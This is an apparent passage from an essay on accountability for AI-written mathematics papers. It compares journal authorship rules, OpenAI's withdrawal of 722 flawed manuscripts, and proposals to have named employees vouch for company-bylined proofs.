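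When only people sign a paper, it is clear who must answer for it. ICMJE expects the corresponding author, who deals with the journal, to stay available after publication and respond to criticism. In August, for example, Alpöge announced an answer to an old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid, who called the paper so poorly written that checking it would take a while. Alpöge agreed and took the blame himself instead of passing it to Claude.

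A company has some advantages over a person in answering for papers. It doesn't retire or change fields, and it can pay for a check of 722 manuscripts at once. OpenAI acted within a day in October, and each withdrawn manuscript now carries a note explaining the gap. But OpenAI was both author and publisher, and it decided which errors counted. A journal editor can retract a paper even when its authors object, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can retract a file in OpenAI's own online repository, and the same holds for Anthropic's. The Leiden Declaration asks mathematical organisations and non-profit research funders to insist on peer-reviewed publication, which would again give an editor the power to retract.

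ICMJE's rules for large research groups could help fix the company byline. A paper may carry a group's name, but the corresponding author has to identify the members who can take credit and responsibility for it. OpenAI and Anthropic could likewise keep the company or the model on the first line and name two or three employees who have read the proof and will answer for it, without claiming to have discovered anything. The Agents4Science checklist, which records how much AI did at each stage, could go next to their names.

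According to Torres, the mathematician Terence Tao announced a public repository on 24 October where volunteers annotate and revise OpenAI's manuscripts by specialty, filling in missing citations and rewriting unclear proofs. They can publish a better version of a proof, but OpenAI decides whether to correct or withdraw the original.
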